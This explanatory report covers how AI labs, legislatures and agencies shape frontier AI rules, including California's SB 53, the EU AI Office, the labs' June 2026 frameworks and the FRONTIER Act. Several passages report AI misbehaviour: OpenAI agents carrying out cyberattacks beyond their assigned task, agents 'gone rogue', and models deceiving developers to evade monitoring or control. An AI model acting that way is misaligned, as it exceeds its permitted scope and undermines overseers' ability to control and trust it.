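# How AI laboratories and policymakers shape the rules for advanced AI

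## Who writes the rules for advanced AI

The rules for advanced AI consist of statutes, agency regulations, technical codes and voluntary agreements on how companies build, test and release the most capable AI models. Legislatures and public agencies hold the formal power to make binding rules. The companies that build the models, often called labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They publish policy proposals, comment on drafts, pay for election campaigns and sometimes write bill text.

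As of December 2026, the European Union has an AI statute in force and a few US states have enacted their own, but Congress has yet to pass one. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, read the result as a mandate to act on AI, though one whose shape is still unclear. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) also found no consensus on which ideas could reach a final bill.

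### Frontier AI and AGI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions differ. Superintelligence refers to more advanced models that exceed human-level intelligence. Executives and politicians often talk about AGI and superintelligence, but most statutes regulate frontier AI without mentioning either term.

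California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning (text reproduced in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A foundation model is one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses. The heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

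Although the worry is about what models can do, rules count the operations used to train them because a legal duty needs a trigger that a company can check. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. Under the criteria for that review, a developer should be able to tell before training whether the law will cover it, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. A count of operations meets these criteria fairly well, but a test such as "matches people at most intellectual work" meets them poorly. Nobody could settle the answer before training, experts would disagree about it afterwards, and the company with the best evidence would have a financial interest in the answer.

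SB 53 addresses the dangers people associate with AGI by listing harms. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

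Compute is only a stand-in for capability, and the choice of threshold greatly affects how many models a law covers. The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations and lets officials designate smaller ones. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. On those estimates, a threshold of 10^25 would cover about eighteen models, while 10^26 would cover three. A company that wants a narrower law can therefore get one by persuading lawmakers to set a higher threshold.

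Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists such bans among the ideas gaining support in both parties. Drafters of these bans will have to define superintelligence in a way that a court can apply.

### The public bodies

Congress can legislate for the whole United States, and its laws can preempt, or override, state law on the same matter. Preemption may set a ceiling, which voids stricter state rules, or a floor, which leaves them in place. The House's main frontier AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, raises this choice. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the July 2026 text would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, and that in November one of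 the bill's two sponsors released an outline that turned the clause into a floor.

State legislatures have done most of the lawmaking. California and New York have enacted frontier AI laws, Illinois has approved one, and bills are pending in Michigan and Massachusetts.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the Commerce Department and tests frontier models. NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes it as industry's primary point of contact in the federal government for this work. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. It works through agreements with the labs, and NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements", so a lab would be free to disregard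 its findings. The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is the British government's counterpart and also tests models.

The European Commission's AI Office has much stronger powers, which Christoph (2026) lists in order of severity in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The office can demand documents from the developer of any general-purpose model. It can evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to source code. It can require corrective measures, up to withdrawal from the market. It can back these powers with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the unit that oversees the riskiest models is small, and Christoph cites a recommendation by the group Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

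### From idea to inspection

Rules often begin as white papers. The Congressional Research Service's *Sources of Legislative Proposals* (2008) lists advocacy and lobby groups among the sources of bills, along with members, committees, the executive branch and the press. These groups supply proposals and then push for action on them. This is normal, and the Library of Congress' *Sources of Legislation* notes that drafts originate "in many diverse quarters" and that the First Amendment protects constituents' right to submit their own. AI labs make proposals too. Anthropic published a transparency framework as a recommendation to legislators while the states were debating their bills, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a policy blueprint in April 2026.

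Sponsors may next circulate a discussion draft to invite objections before they formally introduce a bill. Companies and others can meet the staff responsible for the draft, propose wording, and offer or withhold a public endorsement. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on one such House draft, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, in June 2026. That month, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against a three-year freeze on state AI laws. In July, the same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act, and Trahan's office promptly quoted nine organizations praising it.

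Once a bill has a number, it goes to committee. *The Legislative Process*, a guide to the work of Congress, describes this as the stage when a bill is considered most intensely and the public can be heard. Companies and their trade associations testify at the hearings and lobby over amendments. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill, at its committee hearing in March 2026. In May the association wrote to the governor asking him to veto the bill, but he signed it.

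SB 53 followed the same route in under nine months. According to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the bill was introduced on January 7, 2025, passed the Senate on May 28 and the Assembly on September 12, and was signed on September 29. The expert report cited in the bill's findings came out in June, five months after the bill was introduced. Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned the report after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. In July, legislators added a duty to hire an independent evaluator (an outside body that tests a developer's models or reviews its risk claims), but they removed it from the final text. The law has applied since January 1, 2026, as DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) notes.

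Statutes often leave the detail to an agency. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) describes how this works in the US federal government. Companies can influence the process at several points. They can petition for a rule or sue for one, and agency officials may talk informally with interested parties before proposing anything. Some agencies also use negotiated rulemaking, in which they invite interest groups to meetings and may base the proposed rule on the resulting consensus. Once the proposal is published, anyone can comment, generally for 30 to 60 days. The agency must base its reasoning on the record of data, expert opinion and argument, not on the number of comments for each side, and it must respond to major criticisms. In principle this protects the public from a flood of form letters, but it also favors whoever has the best data, which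 for frontier models is usually the lab.

Europe left much of the detail of the AI Act to a code of practice that sets out how companies can show compliance. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office appointed independent experts to chair four working groups with nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups. Participants could speak in meetings or comment in writing within two weeks, and the Commission counted 354 written submissions on the first draft alone. Developers of general-purpose models also got dedicated workshops with the chairs, on the ground that the code was mainly addressed to them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the finished code, but Meta did not. Under the Commission's guidelines, companies that do not sign can expect more requests for information.

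Companies keep a role even when regulators check compliance. The AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use formal powers if those fail. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding instead of taking further action. California relies more on reports from developers. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and if lives are in imminent danger, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers also submit summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that the attorney general enforces the civil penalties. The incident reports are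 exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders will see mainly an anonymized annual summary.

### Supplying facts, commenting, writing, deciding

"Influence" is a loose word for all this. It covers four activities with quite different consequences.

A company supplies facts when it gives officials test results, incident reports or access to an unreleased model, which they could not easily get on their own. Officials need this help because of information asymmetry, the gap between what a company knows about its systems and what its regulator knows. A company comments when it responds to a text that someone else controls and may leave unchanged. It writes when its own words go into the draft, and it decides when nothing can go ahead without its consent.

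Commenting on rules and writing them overlap in practice, so people confuse them. A comment letter can contain replacement wording, and if the drafter adopts it word for word, the commenter has written part of the rule. The European workshops gave developers more access than other commenters had, but the chairs kept control of the drafting. In a negotiated rulemaking, a company may help write the proposal, but the agency decides whether to use it.

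SB 53 requires each large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework describing how it assesses and limits severe risks, including the thresholds at which it treats a capability as dangerous. The legislature decided that a framework must exist and what topics it must address, but the company writes the content and chooses the thresholds. Voluntary agreements give companies even more discretion, since each signatory decides whether to make any commitment at all. One example is the accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September 2026.

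Campaign spending doesn't fit any of the four. It affects who gets to decide and what they have to fear, but adds no facts or text. In one week of April 2026, the pro-AI super PAC Leading the Future backed five House Democrats, and it reportedly planned to spend on both parties.

When an AI bill fails or loses a clause, opposition from companies is one possible cause among several. In Utah, a Republican's frontier AI bill cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the state Senate. Between those two events, the White House sent a letter declaring itself "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

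### Three views of the labs' part

Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, a feature on the news site Semafor, presented two of the main positions. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argued that regulators need the labs. He said governments are so far behind that they often don't know which questions to ask, and that rules that ignore what industry knows about capabilities, evaluations and training would at best not work. Nathan Leamer, whose group Build American AI has a stake in the answer through its affiliation with Leading the Future, called it a "dangerous fantasy" to regulate AI without working closely with the people who build it.

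Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, replied that AI companies should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author". His position leads to the charge of regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry diverts regulation from the public interest to its own.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Hauser wants government to collect as much information from companies as it can, so he accepts companies supplying facts but objects to their writing the rules. Chilukuri thinks campaign money and the revolving door between government and industry have damaged the trust that cooperation requires. They differ partly on whether officials can get what they need through document demands, model testing and independent evaluators, or can use that knowledge only when the labs help draft the rules. The other question is whether companies' objections caused any clauses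 to be dropped from actual texts, and whether the public lost protection as a result.

The remaining view is that strict rules are themselves the danger. A firm with billions in revenue can pay for evaluators, lawyers and security staff, but a newcomer may not be able to, so a demanding law could shelter the companies already at the frontier, whoever drafted it. Legislators evidently had this problem in mind with SB 53, since its findings mention avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier and its $500 million threshold exempts them from the heavier duties. Whether such thresholds work depends on who bears the costs and on whether growing firms change their plans as they approach the cutoff.

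## What the labs propose

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable AI systems and revoke the licenses of developers that broke its safety standards. Later that month, he and two of his co-founders called for an international authority, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect the most advanced projects, require audits and limit deployment.

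By March 2025 OpenAI wanted much less oversight. In a submission to the Trump administration, it called proposed state AI laws "overly burdensome". According to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Argues Case For AI-Friendly US Rules*, it proposed protecting companies from liability and from state rules on frontier model security if they voluntarily shared information about their models with the federal government.

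OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published a detailed framework for federal policy in June 2026, and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own in July. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found broad agreement among Hassabis, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. All three want outside testing before release, national rules instead of separate state ones, and requirements that apply only to the few models that could cause a catastrophe. They disagree mainly about who should make the final decision to release a model.

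### The plans in outline

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026) centers on "reverse federalism," in which states try out rules first and Congress then adopts them nationwide. Congress would start from the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois and override state laws on the same risks. It would also make CAISI, the federal body that now tests models under voluntary agreements, a permanent institution with its own legal powers and freedom to offer competitive pay.

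Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework eight days later. The company had supported the state laws, which mostly require disclosure, but it argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure was no longer enough. It cited its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Under the framework, developers would test for catastrophic risks, publish the results and allow outside evaluations, and government would gain the authority to "block or deter" dangerous deployments. The Decoder reports that Amodei based the approach on the Federal Aviation Administration, since aircraft must pass technical inspections before they fly.

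In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), Google proposed a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), which industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. Its board would combine independent directors with industry representatives. The best-known precedent is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Google argues that a FARO could pay market salaries and keep up with the technology better than an ordinary agency. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) says he proposed this structure in April and Google adopted it in June.

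Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, described a similar standards body with more power over releases. He was influenced by the government's crackdown on Anthropic, which he called "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In June an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow. Hoping to avoid a similar order, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government had vetted. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation described the result as a de facto licensing scheme. Without a federal law, then, labs may face unpredictable government orders rather than being free to release models as they choose.

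Other companies have mostly reacted to these plans. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the Hassabis proposal, and Elon Musk of xAI called it thoughtful, according to Fortune (2026). Axios heard in July that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was working on his own memo.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of the most capable models; no figure given | Developers above 10^25 training operations that also have over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Developers above 10^26 operations at first, then a capability test | Developers whose models reach benchmark thresholds |
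| Who tests | The developer, CAISI and certified private assessors | The developer and at least one independent evaluator | The developer; outside auditors check its procedures | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories |
| Who can stop a release | Only the developer | An agency or a court, depending on the option lawmakers choose | No express power | The standards body, once its test becomes mandatory |
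| State law | Congress overrides it on frontier risks | Congress overrides it only if federal law is strong, and then narrowly | Federal government leads on national security | No provision |
| Who is liable | Developers, with no blanket safe harbor | Developers, with no immunity for complying | No provision for frontier models | No provision |

### Which companies and which risks

Anthropic's proposal would cover developers that exceed a computing threshold and also meet a test for either revenue or research spending. The spending test would include a well-funded lab that has yet to sell much, which California's revenue test would miss. Anthropic's computing threshold is a tenth of California's. Google would use California's threshold as a placeholder. OpenAI gives no number, but its chief global affairs officer wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that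 the rules should reach only a "handful of well-resourced laboratories".

Google considers its placeholder, a count of operations, both too broad and too narrow as a measure of risk. It wants FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology to replace it promptly with a test of whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Hassabis would use benchmarks from the start and apply them to open and closed models from any country, but exempt all models below the frontier.

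Such tests measure the danger more directly, but they fit poorly with California's criterion that a developer should know before training whether the law will apply. Another issue is who writes the benchmarks. Hassabis expects the standards body to develop its first tests in consultation with the labs, and only later to build private tests that the labs can't train their models to pass.

The labs also list different risks. OpenAI and Anthropic both include loss of control, meaning a model acting outside its developer's control, and the automation of AI research. OpenAI calls the second risk recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI speeds up AI development, and thinks it may become the most consequential safety issue of the coming decade. Google's benchmarks cover only cyberattacks and the four kinds of weapons. Hassabis covers some of what they omit with tests for deception and for attempts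 to bypass safety guardrails.

Google would leave chatbots and other everyday uses mainly to existing law, with some amendments. Gondwe (2026) objects in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* that many harms from these systems build up gradually, through dependency and repeated decisions, and never appear as one clear violation. He argues that Google is helping to define what lawmakers see as an AI problem by choosing which harms need a new institution.

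### Tests, audits and reports

An audit checks whether a company follows its rules and procedures, while an evaluation measures what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. OpenAI wants both. Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it for evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend changes, and the developer would publish the findings along with its response.

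If only a release triggers testing, models that a lab keeps for its own use go untested. OpenAI therefore proposes adding periodic assessments by private organizations certified by CAISI. These assessments would cover powerful internal models, the security of model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) and progress towards recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic relies more on regular reporting. Each developer would publish a risk report at least every six months, covering the models it offers to customers and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. Someone who reads only the public version should judge the level of risk much as someone with all the company's information would. Developers would also certify each year that they had complied with their safety frameworks, and would report critical incidents to the government within 15 days, as California already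 requires. Those incidents include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

Developers would also have to start engaging an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the developer's most capable models and question the company. It would then publish a review stating any disagreement with the report's main claims. Anthropic recognizes that companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator, and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones, particularly in high-stakes cases.

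Google's auditors would have a narrower job, checking once a year whether a lab had followed its own safety framework, based on a predefined set of documents. The lab could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditors finalized their report, which would go to FARO in confidence. Confidentiality would protect trade secrets and sensitive security details, but outsiders wouldn't learn what the auditors had criticized. Google's announcement of the plan, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), describes the audits as voluntary. The white paper allows for compulsory audits of the models themselves once FARO has technical standards to apply.

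All this testing depends on immature methods. Khan (2026) analyzes OpenAI's plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security + Technology, a think tank. She notes that experts have not agreed on how to evaluate recursive self-improvement, loss of control, or even cyber and weapons capabilities. OpenAI would have CAISI develop the methods later, together with the companies it evaluates. Khan also questions the need for a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier labs to examine and a government-run service could be faster and more independent. Anthropic concedes that a mature evaluation industry doesn't exist yet, and would like a government agency to be able to do the work eventually.

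### Who can stop a release

OpenAI says explicitly that CAISI should not approve or block deployments. The proposed law would set a deadline for each evaluation, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff, hardware or anything else, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan points out that the requirement is therefore only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry out evaluations. Congress could weaken it by underfunding the agency, without changing the law. OpenAI does propose barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that lack a recognized safety evaluation, which would give developers with government customers some reason to wait.

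There is a case for keeping the evaluator weak. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency is the way to keep testing from becoming a licensing system. Mowshowitz doubts that a formal limit on the evaluator's power would matter in an emergency. He expects that the executive branch would intervene if the results were alarming enough, whether or not Congress had authorized it. The June order against Anthropic supports his view, but it also shows the drawback of improvising, because nobody had settled in advance how a company could get its models released.

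Anthropic offers lawmakers a range of options. In the main one, an agency reviews the developer's documents and the outside evaluations, and can act in any of four situations:

- The developer hasn't completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had too much of an interest in the outcome.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

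The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek restrictions on models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court for these remedies, as in the draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Lawmakers could also forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk.

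Under that last restriction, if a developer and its evaluator both judged a model safe, officials who disagreed could block it only by showing that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked enough time or access. Axios summarized Amodei's position as support for an agency that can block a release "from Day 1". Anthropic's framework is less definite because it also allows policymakers to start with a lighter approach and revisit the question later.

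Google's white paper gives FARO no express power to block a model. Before releasing a materially new model, a lab would attest that it had followed its framework and applied appropriate standards. Under Hassabis's proposal, labs would at first voluntarily share models for assessment up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass it to enter the US market. This comes close to the licensing that Altman requested in 2023, except that the industry would provide most of the licensing body's money. Gondwe worries that the regulated companies would help fund Google's FARO, supply much of its expertise and sit in its governing structure. Part of this concern applies to Hassabis's industry-funded body, which would consult the labs on its first tests, but he wants its board to include independent technical experts and open-source representatives.

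### What happens to state law

OpenAI wants Congress to preempt state laws on frontier safety once a comprehensive federal framework is in place, while leaving states free to legislate on subjects such as child protection and energy. Google says the federal government should lead on issues important to national security, but does not specify what would happen to existing state laws.

Anthropic proposes that Congress preempt state law only if it enacts a federal regime at least as strong as the toughest measures in the company's framework. Even then, the company says, preemption should cover only the functions Congress has expressly taken over, such as catastrophic-risk testing or evaluator licensing, and courts should resolve any ambiguity in favor of the states.

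Khan objects mainly to the timing of the OpenAI plan. Congress can preempt state laws quickly, but measurement methods, definitions and competent assessors take years to develop. OpenAI describes preemption in far more detail than those other parts, on which the whole regime depends. If Congress passed everything at once, state laws could disappear before the federal system could replace them.

Anthropic's condition deals with only part of this problem. It concerns the strength of the federal law, but a strong law can take effect before the evaluators are ready. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying preemption until the testing works.

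Mowshowitz thought the blueprint was a serious starting point but worried that negotiations in Congress could further weaken the state laws, which are already compromises. If preemption covered every frontier risk and Congress then failed to act again, the public would have given up future state protections in return for modest transparency rules.

OpenAI has since become friendlier to state legislation. In September, Lehane wrote that states should keep legislating until Congress acts, and he endorsed four California bills, including one to designate qualified AI assessors and one to set standards for AI auditors. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the four and had reconsidered after the recent jump in capabilities. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) linked the company's new urgency to incidents in which its own AI agents had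 gone rogue. Still, Lehane presented the June blueprint, which includes preemption, as the path to a federal law.

### Who is liable

OpenAI's position on liability has changed considerably since 2025, when it sought legal protection for companies that cooperated with the government. It now says that developers should remain accountable for severe harms and that the law should contain no "blanket safe harbors", a phrase that leaves room for partial ones. Khan considers this the hardest provision to interpret because OpenAI states it as a single principle, even though liability would create the consequences for breaching the other duties.

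Under Anthropic's proposal, complying with the federal rules would give a company no immunity, safe harbor or presumption in its favor under state law, and people could still sue under state statutes and common law. The government could also seek civil penalties for missed evaluations, missing safety frameworks and unreported incidents. These penalties would rise with the company's global revenue and with repeated violations. Google's plan for frontier models doesn't address who would pay if one of them caused a disaster.

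### Amodei's proposal to slow down

The June plans deal mostly with what a lab must do around the release of a model. By September the labs were also discussing how fast to develop the next one. Hassabis had already suggested that his standards body might coordinate a slowdown if the situation became serious enough, and Lehane called for international standards on when development should slow or stop. On September 12, Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier".

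Amodei gave two reasons for his harder line, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He argued that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to make AI systems safer. He wasn't asking companies to halt training, and he insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

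Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Second, labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, which he expects to be much harder.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the access would be permanent. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that the evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and permissions close to those of Anthropic's internal risk teams. This goes beyond the June framework, in which evaluators mainly review finished models and periodic reports.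 Evaluators who work inside a lab can check whether it follows its stated practices while it is still training a model.

Altman agreed with Amodei the same day and said OpenAI would also adopt the evaluator scheme. Musk wrote "Dario is right", though International Business Times noted that Anthropic is a major customer for his data center capacity. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later said that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

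Anthropic and OpenAI have promised inspection, but any limit on speed still depends on an agreement among competitors. Amodei said some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. Musk's alternative wouldn't address Amodei's first concern, because a lab can withhold a model from the public and still use it to build the next one.

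## What legislators, governments and outside groups propose

Proposals from outside the labs range from a White House request for light national rules to a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently. The FRONTIER Act, which has sponsors from both parties, is roughly in the middle. By September 2026, members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, as Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

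### The White House framework and the Senate

The Trump administration tried to curb state AI laws before it proposed any federal ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trump signed an order that December directing a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws and withholding some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, so the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a legislative framework published on March 20, 2026.

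CSIS describes the framework as a lean, seven-part document that calls for preempting "cumbersome" state laws. According to AP, the administration also used it to ask Congress to protect children, keep electricity costs from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. Those requests concern the everyday effects of AI, but the administration became much more worried about frontier models after Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April. The order Trump signed in June still left federal reviews of new models voluntary.

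Supporters of a single national standard mostly base their case on cost. The chief economist of the trade group CCIA estimated that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on his assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

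Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, also favors loosening federal rules. His SANDBOX Act of September 2025 would let companies ask the White House science office to waive regulations that obstruct an AI product, for two years at a time. A 2023 bill from John Thune, now the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would have required companies to certify that their riskiest systems met federal testing standards. The bill, which never became law, defined those systems by their use, such as running critical infrastructure, rather than by the computing power behind them.

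Timing has also held the Senate back. In June 2026, Semafor asked Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, whether Congress could pass something that year, and she answered, "It's June." Many Democrats preferred to wait for an election that might give them more control over the legislation. The committee planned to consider frontier AI legislation after the labs had published their blueprints, but in mid-September Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive and that Trump still opposed regulation.

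### The Great American AI Act

Work moved faster in the House, where Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft on June 4. The 269-page draft covered frontier models, cybersecurity, research and AI's effects on jobs. It would also have written CAISI into law, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

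A federal proposal would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the proposal with state laws, also lists protections for whistleblowers and a role for independent verification organizations, private bodies that would check developers' work.

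In exchange, the draft included a three-year override of state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, which went well beyond laws on catastrophic risk. Roll Call reported that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would preempt a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks. The office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", a term the draft doesn't distinguish from preemption.

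Safety groups objected mainly to this exchange. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts state law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged that its sweeping preemption, as written, would do more harm than good.

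### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier part of the draft as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23. Co-sponsor Scott Peters credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving the bill (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Another co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, called it "not perfect" but capable of passing.

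The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in a higher tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
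| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verification organization |

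The spending tests distinguish frontier labs from companies that just have large sales, which the June draft's revenue test could not do. But a developer has to meet a sales test as well, so a lab could spend billions on training and stay out of the upper tiers by selling almost nothing. The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if better methods make it possible to train dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to them.

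The annual auditor checks whether a lab has followed its framework, while the verification organization judges whether the framework and the lab's other precautions are good enough. The bill defines "good enough" to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Applying this standard takes a lot of judgment, since the same model could bring enormous benefits by speeding up drug discovery and also help someone design a pathogen.

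To get a license, a verification organization must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its testing methods for approval. It assesses the lab at least every six months, with access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The lab still chooses which licensed organization to hire, so it could look for a lenient one. To limit this risk, the Under Secretary must revoke an organization's license if models it has verified prove inadequately protected, unless the organization had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the lab ignored.

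However, an organization that misses a danger is largely safe from lawsuits. Victims of a catastrophe could sue it only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, nobody may be willing to take the job, but this much protection leaves the threat of losing the license as the main incentive to do it well.

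King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, considers the licensing system the bill's main strength because evaluators can update their methods without waiting for Congress to rewrite technical standards.

The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model's development, release or internal use on a preliminary finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". The lab normally gets advance notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip both if the danger is too close. This provisional order lasts up to 45 days, during which courts can review it only on constitutional grounds. The lab can request a hearing, where the Secretary must show adequate evidence. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with a new finding. A court can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

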